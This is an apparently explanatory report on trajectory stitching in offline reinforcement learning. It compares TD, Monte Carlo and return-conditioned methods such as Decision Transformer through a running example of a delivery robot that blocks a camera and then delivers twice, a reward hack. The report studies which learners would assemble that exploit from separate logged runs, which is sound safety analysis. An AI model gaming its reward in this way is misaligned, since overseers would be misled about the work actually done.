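The theorem helps explain the roughly fivefold reduction in squared error in Cheikhi and Russo's 120-step simulation. The chain has five states in each layer, and runs move from one layer to the next at random. The learner gets 2,000 trajectories. If runs start equally often in each of the five states, about a fifth of the visits to any later state come from a given start, so the coefficient should be roughly 1/5.

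TD's much larger advantage in estimating differences between states, up to a hundredfold, depended on the length of the runs. The Monte Carlo error for these differences grew in proportion to run length, while the TD error stayed about the same.

Another simulation varied when runs from different starts reached a common state. Every run lasted 20 steps. The later the runs met, the smaller TD learning's advantage over Monte Carlo became, and when they met only at the end, the two methods gave identical estimates.

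### Crossing time and the choice between actions

A policy depends on differences between values, so Cheikhi and Russo also analyse the error in comparing two states or actions. Their key quantity is the trajectory crossing time, H(s, s'). It is the expected number of steps until a run from one starting point reaches a state that a run from the other has already visited, when the runs are paired to cross as early as possible. The runs can reach the shared state at different times, and they count as having crossed once both have ended.

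For a large number of runs *n*, the squared error of the TD estimate of the difference is at most about

2 × σ² × H(s, s') / (n × p)

where σ² is the largest one-step variance in any state and *p* is the probability that a run visits the rarer of the two starting points. The comparable Monte Carlo error grows with the full remaining length of the runs.

The crossing time matters because the TD estimates for both actions use the same value for the shared state, so any error in that value cancels when they are compared. Suppose the robot has two ways of blocking the camera that both lead straight to B, but one carries a penalty of 0.1. A TD learner will estimate the difference as 0.1 even if its value for B is badly wrong. A Monte Carlo learner compares two separate averages, each with its own noise from what happened in B, and may need many runs to detect the difference.

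The comparison between blocking and delivering honestly does not benefit in this way. An honest delivery ends the run without going through B, so any error in the value of B directly affects the comparison. TD learning can therefore be very good at choosing between two setups for the same exploit and still misjudge whether the exploit is worth setting up.

### States that remember how the agent got there

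Pooling also depends on what the state records. If the checkout state in Cheikhi and Russo's web-page example also recorded which version of the page the customer saw, there would be 100 separate checkout states and no data to pool. TD learning would then give the same estimates as Monte Carlo learning.

The same change would separate the two halves of the camera exploit. If the robot's state distinguished "I blocked the camera" from "the camera was already blocked", the log would contain a double delivery only from the second state. In the first state, the robot only ever stopped, so the best recorded value would be 0. Even Q-learning would then give blocking a value of 0, unless it treated the two states as similar.

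If the history affects what happens next, for example because the robot's box covers only half the lens, remembering it prevents a false estimate by keeping the two cases apart. Otherwise, the extra detail discards useful data. *Monte Carlo Methods* notes that Monte Carlo learning may be less affected when a state leaves out something relevant, because it does not use the estimated value of the next state.

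### Mixing the two targets

Many learners mix observed and bootstrapped returns. TD(λ), for example, averages over *n*-step targets, weighting each in proportion to λⁿ⁻¹. The lecture slides *Eligibility Traces* call this average the λ-return. Once a run has ended, its full observed return gets all the remaining weight.

The setup run in the delivery example offers two targets for blocking. The one-step target uses the value of B, and if the learner uses the highest Q-value there, it equals 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The two-step target is the return that the robot actually received, which was 0. The λ-return is therefore

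(1 − λ) × 1.8 + λ × 0 = 1.8(1 − λ)

Blocking is worth more than 1 only if λ is below 4/9. At λ = 0.3 it is worth 1.26, so the learner chooses the exploit. At λ = 0.9 it is worth 0.18, so the learner delivers honestly.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the step-by-step form of this calculation. After each step, the learner computes the TD error, which is the target r + γV(s') minus the current estimate V(s). It then adjusts its value estimates for the states it has visited, using a record for each state called an eligibility trace. The learner multiplies each trace by γλ at every step, so states visited earlier receive a smaller share of each new error.

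In the setup run, with a learning rate of 1, the move into B first raises the value of blocking from 0 to 1.8. The robot then stops in B, which the learner had valued at 2, so the next TD error is −2. The trace for blocking has shrunk to 0.9λ by then, so the value of blocking falls by 1.8λ, again leaving 1.8(1 − λ). The trace passes credit and blame along a single run, and the stored value of B is the only part of the calculation that comes from another run.

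This penalty applies only once, however long the setup is, because the logged run departs from the exploit at only one point. Suppose the setup takes *k* steps and the logged run completes all of them before stopping in B. Repeated updates then bring the value of the first step to 2 × 0.9ᵏ × (1 − λ). With λ = 0.3, the exploit has a higher value than the honest delivery for setups of up to three steps, compared with six for pure Q-learning.

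Some methods remove it altogether. Watkins's Q(λ), a variant of Q-learning, stops using the observed rewards at the first action that is not the best under its current value estimates. In the setup run, that action is the stop in B, so blocking gets its full value of 1.8. A system that uses long observed returns can therefore still stitch, depending on how it handles logged runs that depart from its preferred policy.

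### Monte Carlo and TD critics in practice

Two studies from 2026 had mixed results on which target works better on long tasks. Both trained critics, models that estimate values to guide a policy.

*ProAct* (2026) added a Monte Carlo critic to the training of language-model agents that play the puzzle games 2048 and Sokoban. The critic improved final scores in both games with both PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning algorithms for language models. Monte Carlo returns can therefore be useful for long tasks even though they do not pass value between runs. The experiment only compared training with and without this critic, so it does not measure how a TD critic would have performed.

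*SEEQ* (Singh, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two targets directly on two-armed robots. A policy trained by imitation proposes eight short sequences of actions, and a Q-function chooses among them. Hanging a shirt takes one to two minutes and packing groceries takes one to three, so a reward for finishing the task arrives long after most of the actions that led to it.

The paper's method, SeeQ, divides each task into subtasks, such as grasping an object, and estimates only the value of completing the current subtask. Its bootstrapped target uses the best of eight actions that the imitation policy proposes. A SARSA version instead uses the next action recorded in the data. Each method had 24 trials per task.

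| Critic | Successes at hanging a shirt | Successes at packing groceries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9 |
| Monte Carlo, whole task | 9 | 10 |
| TD with the best of eight actions, whole task | 12 | 9 |
| SARSA, one subtask at a time | 13 | 10 |
| SeeQ, one subtask at a time | 22 | 17 |

Over the whole task, a difference of three successes in 24 trials could easily be chance, so neither target was clearly better. In a recorded run that Singh and colleagues examined, the whole-task TD critic gave almost no signal for most of the run, while the Monte Carlo critic's estimates were noisy. Bootstrapping can in principle carry value back over any distance, but it did not do so reliably here.

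SeeQ differs from the SARSA version in using the best of eight proposed next actions for the target, instead of the recorded one. This change raised the number of successes from 13 to 22 on one task and from 10 to 17 on the other. The result supports the view that maximisation adds a benefit beyond that of bootstrapping, although Singh and colleagues did not test whether the successful runs combined pieces of different recordings.

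SeeQ also never bootstraps across the boundary between subtasks. If blocking the camera were one subtask and delivering parcels the next, blocking would get no credit for the second parcel. For the same reason, a subtask's value can omit consequences that have nothing to do with reward hacking. Singh and colleagues give the example of a robot that knocks over one object while packing another, which makes later work harder without lowering the value of the current subtask.

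## Why return-conditioned policies such as Decision Transformer do not join trajectories

Monte Carlo and TD learners choose actions by comparing estimated values, whereas a return-conditioned policy chooses actions to match the return the operator requests. On the delivery log, a return-conditioned policy will not reliably find the exploit, because no run from A earned the return the exploit would bring. Unlike Monte Carlo learning, however, it can reproduce a complete exploit that appears in the log only once, which matters for safety.

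### Training and prompting

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu et al., 2021) treats reinforcement learning as a prediction task like the one language models perform. Its network is a transformer, as in most language models, and takes as input the return from each logged step to the end of the run, followed by the state and action at that step. The network is trained to predict each action from the items before it. The returns are undiscounted sums of rewards, so γ is 1 in this section unless a value learner is involved.

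*Free from Bellman Completeness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes how the operator's target return changes during a run. The policy picks an action given the current state and the target, the environment returns a reward, and the program subtracts that reward from the target before the next step. If the operator requests a return of 2 and the first action earns nothing, the target is still 2 at the second step.

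Decision Transformer reads a window of recent steps, while simpler versions of the method read only the current state. In the delivery example, this difference determines what the robot can do after it has blocked the camera.

### The ideal return-conditioned policy

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, work out what such a policy would do with unlimited data and a network that can represent any function. (David Brandfonbrener also led the 2021 study of one-step improvement.) Training minimises

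−Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ, g)

over all logged steps, where g is the return of the run. The policy that minimises this sum copies the logged frequencies. In each state, it takes an action as often as the behaviour policy took it in the runs that returned g. Bayes' rule turns this into

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

Here β(a | s) is how often the behaviour policy took action *a* in state *s*, P(g | s, a) is how often the return g followed that action, and P(g | s) is how often g followed the state overall. Suppose the behaviour policy takes an action in 20% of its visits to a state, and the requested return follows 50% of the visits where it takes that action and 25% of all visits. The new policy then takes the action in 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 40% of its visits.

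If no logged run from *s* returned g, the formula divides zero by zero and gives no answer. With the return counted from the current step onwards, the three delivery runs lead to this policy:

| State | Request for 0 | Request for 1 | Request for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (camera clear) | Block the camera | Deliver one parcel | Undefined |
| B (camera blocked) | Stop | Undefined | Deliver twice |

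A request for a return of 1 in A produces the honest delivery. A request for 0 makes the robot block the camera. Blocking earns nothing, so the request is still 0 in B, where the robot stops. A request for 2 is undefined because no run from A returned 2.

The exploit would require the operator to request a return of 0 in A, the worst possible result, and then raise the request to 2 in B. The subtraction rule never raises the target here. Even this schedule works only if the policy reads only the current state and not the history. In the training data, "A, block, B" is always followed by stopping with a return of 0, so for a policy that also reads the history, a request for 2 is undefined in B as well.

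The result changes if the log contains a single complete exploit. Suppose there are 1,000 runs from A, the robot blocks the camera in 100 of them, and in one of those it goes on to deliver twice. The ideal policy's chance of blocking when the operator requests 2 is then

0.1 × 0.01 / 0.001 = 1

It also delivers twice in B, so it carries out the exploit every time. A Monte Carlo learner trained on the same log would value blocking at only about 0.018. Return conditioning therefore protects against exploits that no run contained, but it can amplify a rare exploit that did occur. A real network might not learn much from one run in 1,000, but nothing in the training objective corrects for the exploit being unrepresentative.

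### Three conditions for success

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a bound on how far the policy can fall short of the request. They consider runs of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and write f(s) for the return that the operator requests in state *s*. The theorem has three assumptions:

- **Return coverage.** From every starting state, at least a share α of the logged runs achieved the requested return.
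- **Near-determinism.** In every state, each action leads to one particular reward and next state, except with probability at most ε.
- **Consistent targets.** The request falls by exactly the reward received, so f(s) = r + f(s').

The expected shortfall then satisfies

requested return − actual return ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

In a fully deterministic environment, ε is 0, so the policy earns exactly the return the operator requests, as long as α is above 0. If the operator requests the best achievable return, the policy is optimal.

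The delivery example is deterministic, and the subtraction rule keeps the targets consistent. A requested return of 1 from A has a coverage of one half, and the policy earns 1. The best achievable return from A is 2, but it has zero coverage, so the guarantee does not apply to it. Q-learning needs only the individual steps of the exploit, and the log contains them all.

Near-determinism matters because return conditioning does not distinguish good decisions from lucky ones. Suppose one action always returns 0.9, and another returns 1 in one run out of ten and 0 otherwise. Only the second action ever returns 1, so a policy conditioned on a return of 1 always chooses it and gets 0.1 on average. In this example, the operator could fix the problem by requesting 0.9.

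In another of the paper's examples, no requested return makes the policy reliably choose the better action. With ε set to 0.1, the good action returns 1 in 90% of cases and the bad action does so in 10%, but the behaviour policy chose the good action in only 10% of runs and the bad one in the rest. Each action therefore accounts for half of the runs that returned 1, so a policy asked for 1 chooses between them at random and averages 0.5 instead of 0.9. The only other return in the log is 0, and requesting it gives a worse result. The same bias could favour an exploit that succeeds only by luck. If its rare success gives the highest return in the log, requesting that return makes the policy more likely to attempt the exploit, even if its average return is poor.

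### Why collecting more runs may not help

Return coverage can require an unrealistic amount of data even when the environment is deterministic. In an example from the same paper, the first action selects one of two routes. On the better route, each correct action gives a reward of 1, but the behaviour policy chooses the correct action only 10% of the time. On the worse route, the reward is 0.5 and the behaviour policy chooses correctly half the time. After a mistake on either route, the agent receives no further reward.

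A return of 2 requires two correct actions on the better route, which has a probability of 1 in 100, or four on the worse route, which has a probability of 1 in 16. A policy asked for a return of 2 is therefore more likely to take the worse route. The same is true for every other whole-number return that the worse route can produce. The policy is more likely to take the better route only when asked for a return above H/2, which the worse route cannot produce. If runs last 20 steps, at most one logged run in ten billion achieves such a return. By contrast, a method based on dynamic programming needs only enough examples of each individual step.

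Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this problem using random walks by a simulated point in a plane. The goal region gave a reward of 1, and a larger ring around it gave a reward of −1 per step. Walks that reached the goal usually spent longer in the ring than in the goal, so few or none had a positive return. Neither Decision Transformer nor RvS, a simpler return-conditioned policy that uses only the current state, learned to achieve a positive return. Both did well when the reward rose gradually towards the goal, although implicit Q-learning still did better.

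### Tests of stitching

The paper's three-state counterexample closely resembles the delivery example. Two processes generate the data, and every run lasts two steps. The first process always starts in s₀ and chooses at random between two actions, one of which leads to s₂, where it always takes the action that gives no reward. The second always starts in s₁, moves to s₂, and takes the action that gives a reward of 1.

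The test starts in s₀, where the policy's response to a requested return of 1 is undefined because every run from there returned 0. If the operator requests 0, the policy chooses at random. If the operator then raised the request to 1 in s₂, the policy would succeed half of the time, and no other schedule of requests does better. In the delivery example, raising the request partway through would always work, because the honest run returned 1, so a policy asked for 0 chooses blocking. More data would not help in either case.

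Zhou and colleagues prove more generally that any return-conditioned method that reads only the current state can fail, even in a deterministic environment with a log covering every action in every state. For each such method, there is an environment and log of this kind for which the policy's return is at least 1/2 below the best possible. Their proof constructs two environments with different rewards that produce identical training examples, so the method must fail in at least one. The delivery log's training examples lose information in a related way. Each contains only a state, a return and an action, so "A, 0, block" does not record that blocking leads to B.

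A neural network always outputs some action, even when the ideal policy is undefined, so Brandfonbrener and colleagues also tested whether generalisation could produce good actions in those cases. They added a wall to the point-moving task and built two datasets. In the first, called stitch-easy, some runs go upwards from the start and others go from the left side to the goal. RvS did almost as well as the dynamic programming methods. Decision Transformer failed completely because it conditions on its history, which matched the runs from the start, and those runs all continued to the top.

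The second dataset, stitch-hard, adds runs that go from the start to the right, so moving right becomes the most common first move. On this dataset, RvS did no better than imitating the highest-return runs. The paper concludes that in the easier test RvS had imitated the most common first move until it reached a state where the request did point to the goal, rather than using the request to find the route. TD3+BC, one of the two dynamic programming methods in the comparison, also struggled on stitch-hard.

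The first test suggests how a return-conditioned policy could join the steps of an exploit by accident. If the operator requests 2 in A, a network that reads only the current state might fall back on the logged action frequencies. With the three-run log, it would then block the camera half of the time. The request would still be 2 in B, where the network has learned to deliver twice. A different network might treat a request for 2 as similar to a request for 1 and deliver honestly. The risk is highest when the setup step is already the usual behaviour.

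### Where return conditioning fails and where it wins

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also compared the methods on standard datasets and found the largest gap on the ant mazes, in which a simulated four-legged robot must reach a goal and the logged behaviour is very erratic. *QHyer* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects scores for these mazes. Decision Transformer scored 64.5 and 60.5 on the two datasets for the smallest maze, below 1 on the two for the medium maze, and 0 on the two for the large one.

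Decision Transformer outperformed both dynamic programming methods on a task in which a robot hand manipulates a pen. The log contains only 25 human demonstrations, so it covers few states, but the demonstrations are good. TD3+BC was highly unstable on this log. The dynamic programming methods recovered when trained on 5,000 expert runs.

Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez (2022), in *Q-learning Decision Transformer*, found that Decision Transformer has another advantage when rewards arrive late. They used simulated walking and running robots to compare it with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the values of actions that the log does not support. In the delayed version of the tasks, the robot receives its whole reward at the last step.

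| Task (moderately good data) | CQL, normal rewards | CQL, delayed reward | Decision Transformer, normal rewards | Decision Transformer, delayed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 68.6 | 23.4 | 59.7 | 57.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 48.9 | 1.2 | 41.8 | 42.1 |
| Walker2d | 83.3 | 0.1 | 74.1 | 71.0 |

The delay hardly affects Decision Transformer, because the total return of a run stays the same. CQL has to pass the final reward back through every earlier step, and it almost completely failed to do so on two of the three tasks. A late reward could therefore prevent a value learner from crediting the steps that set up an exploit, while a return-conditioned policy could still copy the exploit from a complete run. Zhou and colleagues describe a theoretical advantage of return conditioning when the logs contain an expert run. In one family of environments, return conditioning needs only a small policy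 network of fixed size, while a value network must grow with the number of states to satisfy a condition called Bellman completeness.

Decision Transformer can exceed the best return in its data. Yamagata and colleagues used a grid of 36 cells in which each step gives a reward of −10 and reaching the goal gives 100. They trained on 100 random runs, the best of which totalled −10. Decision Transformer still averaged 15.9, so some generalisation or recombination must have occurred. CQL averaged 40.0, and the best possible total is 50. However, on a hopping-robot dataset with the best runs removed, Decision Transformer did not beat the best remaining run, while CQL generally did.

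### Repairs that add learned values

Several methods try to restore stitching while keeping the stability of supervised learning. The most common approach gives the policy learned values, but whether this also restores exploits stitched together from different trajectories depends on how the method learns those values.

Yamagata and colleagues' Q-learning Decision Transformer first trains CQL on the log. It then works backwards through each run and compares the return from each state with CQL's value for that state. If CQL's value is higher, that value replaces the return in the labels of the earlier steps. Finally, the method trains an ordinary Decision Transformer on the new labels. On the small grid, this raised the average total from 15.9 to 42.2.

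Results on larger mazes were mixed. With a reward only at the goal, relabelling raised Decision Transformer's score from 19.5 to 54.2 on a U-shaped maze and from 1.4 to 35.0 on a large one, but left it at about 10 on a medium one. CQL alone scored higher on all three. Errors in CQL's value estimates can also make relabelling harmful. On one Walker2d robot dataset with delayed rewards, CQL overestimated the value of most states, and relabelling reduced Decision Transformer's score from 64.6 to 30.3.

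In the delivery example, relabelling raises the label for blocking the camera from 0 to 2, because the setup run earned nothing after it reached B but the learned value of B is 2. A request for 2 in A now matches a label in the training data, so it makes the robot block the camera. A policy that reads only the current state then delivers twice, which completes the exploit. In the training data, blocking is still followed only by "stop", so a policy that reads the history completes the exploit only if the network gives more weight to the request than to the history.

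Other methods use a critic during training. According to *QHyer* (Lei and colleagues), the Critic-Guided Decision Transformer uses one to match the expected returns of its actions to the target. *Value-Guided Decision Transformer* (Zheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives more weight to logged actions with above-average learned values and also pushes the policy towards high-valued actions. At each step after training, it generates actions for several requested returns and uses the learned values to choose among them. In *QHyer*'s comparison, Value-Guided Decision Transformer scored 88.0 on a medium maze where Decision Transformer scored 8.2.

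This selection step can produce the unusual schedule that the delivery exploit needs. In A, a request for 0 yields blocking and a request for 1 yields an honest delivery. With Q-learning's values, the critic scores blocking at 1.8 and the honest delivery at 1, so the step selects blocking. In B, it selects delivering twice if any request yields that action. The outcome depends on the critic's targets, however. Zheng and colleagues use *n*-step targets, and a two-step target from the setup run would give blocking a value of 0.

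Some newer methods learn values without bootstrapping. In *Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization*, Lei, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) first estimate how well the logged behaviour did after each action. They then train the policy to predict the highest such value available in a state and to choose an action that matches it. The predicted value serves as the target, so the operator does not have to guess one. Across six ant-maze datasets, their method scored a total of 316.4, compared with 126.3 for Decision Transformer and 432.0 for implicit Q-learning.

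QHyer combines a similar request with a more accurate value estimator and a network that adapts how much history it uses. Its total was 483.4, compared with 378.0 for implicit Q-learning in the same comparison. (The 432.0 in the 2025 paper is a sum of best scores during training.) Even the highest totals do not clearly show stitching, because a better network was enough for most of the gain over Decision Transformer. Decision Mamba, which keeps the ordinary returns and changes only the type of network, scored 374.0 in the same comparison.

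With exact Monte Carlo values, neither method would find the delivery exploit, because the honest delivery has the highest value in A. The same limit follows from QHyer's theory, which defines the best value of an action as the best outcome that any logged run achieved after taking it, and assumes that a minimum share of the runs through that action achieved this outcome. No run that blocked the camera did better than 0, so the theory's "optimal stitched" policy would not block it. In practice, the network might still overestimate the value of blocking if B resembles states that led to high returns in other runs.

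### A repair that changes the length of the history

*Elastic Decision Transformer* (2023) tries to join trajectories while the policy is running, without changing the returns. At each step, it estimates the highest return achievable with different lengths of history and uses the length with the highest estimate. If the current run is going badly, the policy can drop the history before a shared state and continue as if it had reached that state in a better run. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that too much history can make the model continue a poor trajectory, while too little can remove useful context.

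After the delivery robot has blocked the camera, the elastic policy estimates a return of 0 from the full history but 2 from state B alone, so it drops the history and delivers twice. In A, it has no earlier history to drop and the highest return in the log is 1, so it delivers honestly. Dropping the history would therefore let the robot finish the exploit if it blocked the camera by chance, but it does not lead the robot to block the camera. Relabelled returns do, so combining the two methods could produce the whole sequence.

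The benchmark results are consistent with this limitation but don't prove that it causes them. In the comparison by Lei, Zhuang and colleagues, Elastic Decision Transformer scored a total of 126.7 on the six ant-maze datasets, almost the same as the original Decision Transformer's 126.3.

### A repair that simulates new runs

Zhou and colleagues restore stitching by adding complete joined runs to the training data. Their method, MBRCSL, trains one network to predict the next state and reward, and another to imitate the behaviour policy from the current state. It uses both to simulate complete runs and keeps those whose predicted return is higher than any in the log. It then trains a return-conditioned policy on these runs.

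The first test of MBRCSL used a maze with two kinds of logged run. One takes a detour to the goal, and the other covers only the first part of a shorter route. The highest return in the log was 71.8. Decision Transformer averaged 57.2, and MBRCSL averaged 91.5.

The robot-arm tasks most closely match a reward hack whose setup and exploit are separate steps. Each task has two phases, such as opening a drawer and then taking out an object. Some logged runs attempt only the first phase, and the others start with it already complete and attempt only the second. The reward is 1 for completing the second phase and 0 otherwise. The table gives the share of successful attempts.

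| Task | Decision Transformer | Imitation of all runs | CQL | MBRCSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object and place it | 0 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Open a drawer and take out an object | 0 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Clear a blocked drawer, open it and take out an object | 0 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

Decision Transformer never succeeded, as the theory would predict. Plain imitation did surprisingly well on the two drawer tasks without using returns or values. This is probably because most first-phase runs on these tasks succeed (about 70% and 90%), and a finished first phase looks like the start of a second-phase run, so a policy that imitates the usual behaviour in each state continues into the second phase. In the delivery example, a policy that imitates the three logged runs would block the camera in half of its runs from A and deliver twice in half of those, so a quarter of its runs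 from A would contain the complete exploit. A reviewer therefore cannot rule out joined exploits just because the training method does not bootstrap.

MBRCSL would make this exploit more common. About a quarter of the simulated runs from A would contain it, with a predicted return of 2. The published filter would discard these joined runs because it keeps only runs with a return above the highest in the log, and the logged exploit run also earned 2. A filter that compared only runs with the same starting state would keep them, since the best logged run from A earned 1. The final policy would then carry out the exploit when the operator requested a return of 2.

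Long setups would be harder to find, because every choice in the simulation has to be correct by chance. MBRCSL is easier to oversee than Q-learning in one respect, because it generates the complete exploit as a simulated run that a reviewer could read before the final policy is trained.

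## When two trajectories count as passing through the same state

In the delivery example, the setup run ends in exactly the state where the exploit run starts. Exact matches like this are rare in large environments. Bortkiewicz and colleagues compare an ant crawling on a sheet of paper, which often crosses its own path, with a fly in an empty room, which almost never does. Camera images vary in far more ways than a fly's position, so two views of the same blocked lens will differ in at least a few pixels. A language-model agent's transcript also practically never repeats.

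If no two runs ever share a state, Cheikhi and Russo's pooling coefficient is 1 everywhere, and a tabular learner doesn't join any runs together. Whether a non-tabular learner joins the setup run to the exploit run depends on which states it treats as alike.

### Similar states instead of identical ones

Learners in large environments usually replace the table with a neural network, which computes every value from one shared set of weights. As *META-Learning Eligibility Traces for More Sample Efficient Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) explains, updating one entry in a table leaves the others unchanged, whereas updating a network at one state also changes the values of many other states. This can make the values of similar states more accurate, but the network, unlike the table, can't get every value exactly right.

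A small linear model shows how this can join two runs that share no state. Suppose the model describes a scene by four features: a dark lens, a coat, a sheet and a box. It estimates the value of delivering twice by adding the weights of the features present. In the exploit run, a coat hangs over the camera and the reward is 2. If the weights start at zero and training adjusts them in small steps to reduce the error, "dark lens" and "coat" each end with a weight of 1.

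In the setup run, the robot covers the lens with a box and then stops. The log contains no double delivery behind a box, but the weight for "dark lens" already gives that action a value of 1. Blocking the camera is therefore worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, just below the honest delivery's value of 1.

Suppose the data also include a second exploit run, in which a sheet covers the lens. Both rewarded scenes have a dark lens, so the weight on "dark lens" rises to 4/3, while "coat" and "sheet" get 2/3 each. Delivering twice behind the box is now worth 4/3 and blocking is worth 1.2, so the learner prefers the exploit. With *n* different coverings in the exploit runs, a share *n*/(*n* + 1) of the reward carries over to the box. Varied exploit runs can therefore make up for the lack of an exact crossing state.

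A neural network also learns which features to use. *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning* (Greydanus and Olah, 2019) describes function approximation (using a network or similar model instead of a table) as a way of merging nearby paths. When two recorded runs cross, TD learning in effect averages over four paths: the two recorded ones and the two that switch from one run to the other at the crossing. A network can also merge runs that come close without crossing. It may merge the wrong paths early in training, but it can learn from experience which states are really near each other.

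### Exact and generalised stitching

Bortkiewicz and colleagues distinguish three cases by comparing the training data with the test. In each case, the agent has to get from a start *s* to a goal *g*.

- In the case without stitching, the data contain complete runs from starts to goals, and the test uses a new pair of the same kind. For example, the log shows robots blocking cameras and delivering twice in several warehouses, and the test takes place in another warehouse.
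- In exact stitching, as in the original delivery log, the two runs share a waypoint, which in that log is state B.
- In generalised stitching, one run goes from *s* to *w'* and another from a different waypoint *w''* to *g*, and no waypoint links *s* to *g* exactly. The setup run that ends with a box over the lens and the exploit run that starts with a coat over it are an example.

They also distinguish closed from open settings. In a closed setting, the agent can solve the test without leaving the states in the training data, while in an open setting a typical efficient solution is likely to leave them. The original delivery example is closed because the log contains both A and B. It would become open if the robot tended to leave the box at an angle that appears in none of the runs. An open test therefore measures how well the agent handles unfamiliar states as well as how well it joins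 segments.

### The box-moving experiments

Bortkiewicz and colleagues tested these cases in a grid where an agent moves boxes to target positions. They used two tasks:

| Task | Training | Test | Type of stitching | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarters | Move the boxes from one quarter of the grid to an adjacent one | Move them to the diagonally opposite quarter | Exact | Open |
| Few-to-Many | Some boxes start on targets, and the agent moves the rest | No box starts on a target, and the agent moves them all | Generalised | Closed |

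In Quarters, the agent can solve the test by making two adjacent moves in a row, each of which it has practised separately. Few-to-Many is closed because the state records only where the boxes are, and the goal specifies the targets. The agent has therefore seen each arrangement of boxes in training, but not the combination of arrangement and goal.

The experiments compared three algorithms. DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, received a reward of 1 when all boxes were on their targets. C-learning and contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL) use no rewards. They learn which states tend to follow an action by distinguishing states that did follow it from randomly chosen ones. The experiments included TD and Monte Carlo versions of both DQN and C-learning, while CRL is a Monte Carlo method.

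Each agent collected 500 million steps of experience online, in runs of 100 steps with γ = 0.99. The paper's text gives 5 million network updates, although its table of settings lists 1 million. The researchers trained each method with five random seeds and measured how often it got every box onto its target. The generalisation gap is their term for the difference between performance on the training and test tasks.

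On the Quarters task in a 6×6 grid with one box, TD-trained DQN was nearly perfect in both training and testing, while CRL and the Monte Carlo version of C-learning had a large generalisation gap. With more boxes, only DQN kept meaningful test performance, and with four boxes it too fell to 0%.

The number of possible states helps explain the collapse. A 6×6 grid has 36 positions for one box but 58,905 arrangements of four identical boxes. The agent should first move all the boxes to an adjacent quarter and then on to the goal. If it moves one box towards the goal too early, it creates an arrangement that it never saw in training. Bortkiewicz and colleagues inspected the runs and found more of these failures as the number of boxes grew. DQN's failure therefore shows that bootstrapping was not enough to produce a working joined strategy, but not that it stopped passing value between familiar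 states.

Monte Carlo methods did much better on Few-to-Many. With four boxes in a 5×5 grid, CRL still performed well in the test when one box had always started on its target during training. The gap widened for every method as more boxes started on their targets, because the agents had less practice at moving several boxes in one run. TD-trained DQN remained the best method in these harder versions.

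In a three-box comparison, the agents practised moving two boxes and then had to move all three. Every method except Monte Carlo DQN had a fairly small gap, and TD-trained DQN had almost none. The researchers think Monte Carlo DQN did badly mainly because it explored poorly.

They then replaced the standard critic, which had two layers of 256 units, with a larger one that had two blocks of four 1,024-unit layers. The gap narrowed for both TD and Monte Carlo methods. CRL, Monte Carlo DQN and TD-trained C-learning gained the most.

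The paper later appeared at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, as *Is Temporal-Difference Learning the Only Path to Stitching in RL?*. The original title was a question about whether TD learning was the "gold standard". The abstract now describes Monte Carlo methods as often stitching, rather than as able to stitch. It also drops the claim that the gap between TD and Monte Carlo methods is much smaller than the gap between small and large networks, and states more cautiously that the difference between the methods narrows as networks grow. The success rates above come from the 2025 version.

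### Could a Monte Carlo learner join the exploit?

These results show that bootstrapping is neither necessary nor sufficient for stitching. A Monte Carlo learner with a large network might therefore also join a setup from one trajectory to an exploit from another, so developers cannot rule this out by avoiding bootstrapped targets.

The experiments give weaker evidence for this risk than for stitching in general. The clearest Monte Carlo successes came from CRL and C-learning, which learn to reach goals without using rewards. Monte Carlo DQN, the closest match to the reward-based learners in the delivery example, was the exception. The agents also collected their own data, so the results do not show what these methods would learn from a fixed log.

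A Monte Carlo network of any size will not select blocking the camera if it accurately fits the recorded return of 0 for that action. To value blocking above 1, its estimate would have to move more than halfway from that 0 toward the 2 earned by the double delivery. A value above 1 is more plausible for a way of blocking the camera that is not in the log, because no recorded return conflicts with it.

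A goal-reaching learner avoids this problem because it does not evaluate the setup run by its reward. In the setup run, blocking leads to a covered camera, and in the exploit run, two parcels are delivered after the camera is covered. If the network represents blocking as close to "camera covered", and "camera covered" as close to "two parcels delivered", it may also represent blocking as fairly close to the final goal. Bortkiewicz and colleagues suggest that this kind of implicit joining in the representations explains their Monte Carlo results.

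Some networks have such a relationship built into their structure. A quasimetric network estimates the distance between states so that the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. If blocking the camera takes one step and delivering twice takes another, the estimated distance from the start to the double delivery cannot exceed two steps, even though no run included both steps. *Scaling Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Multistep Quasimetric Distances* describes earlier work that used this structure to stitch long behaviours together. In the box-moving grid, however, a quasimetric version of CRL did worse than ordinary CRL. Bortkiewicz and colleagues think the extra structure was unnecessary because distances in the grid are the same in both directions.

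Monte Carlo methods can also compete on tasks that need stitching when they learn from fixed logs. *MSPR* (2026) tested several methods on datasets of short fragments, none of which reaches the test goals. On a medium ant maze, CRL scored 53, compared with 34 for a goal-reaching version of implicit Q-learning, which bootstraps. Plain imitation scored 45, so some successful routes may not have needed learned values. HIQL, which combines bootstrapped values with intermediate goals, scored highest at 93. Choosing good intermediate goals may have mattered more there than the choice between Monte Carlo and bootstrapped targets.

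Lei and colleagues plot a route that QHyer takes through a medium ant maze, from the start through the middle corridor to the goal. QHyer learns its values without bootstrapping. The plot illustrates what a joined route looks like, but one example is little evidence of how reliably the method finds such routes.

Ghugare and colleagues had been more sceptical about methods based on supervised learning. They argued that stitching requires generalising to pairs of states and goals that never occur together in the data, which is harder than generalising to new examples of familiar pairs, so they did not expect these methods to stitch even with large datasets and models. Their argument explains why stitching is not guaranteed, but the box-moving results show that related Monte Carlo methods can sometimes do it.

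### When a blocked camera only looks blocked

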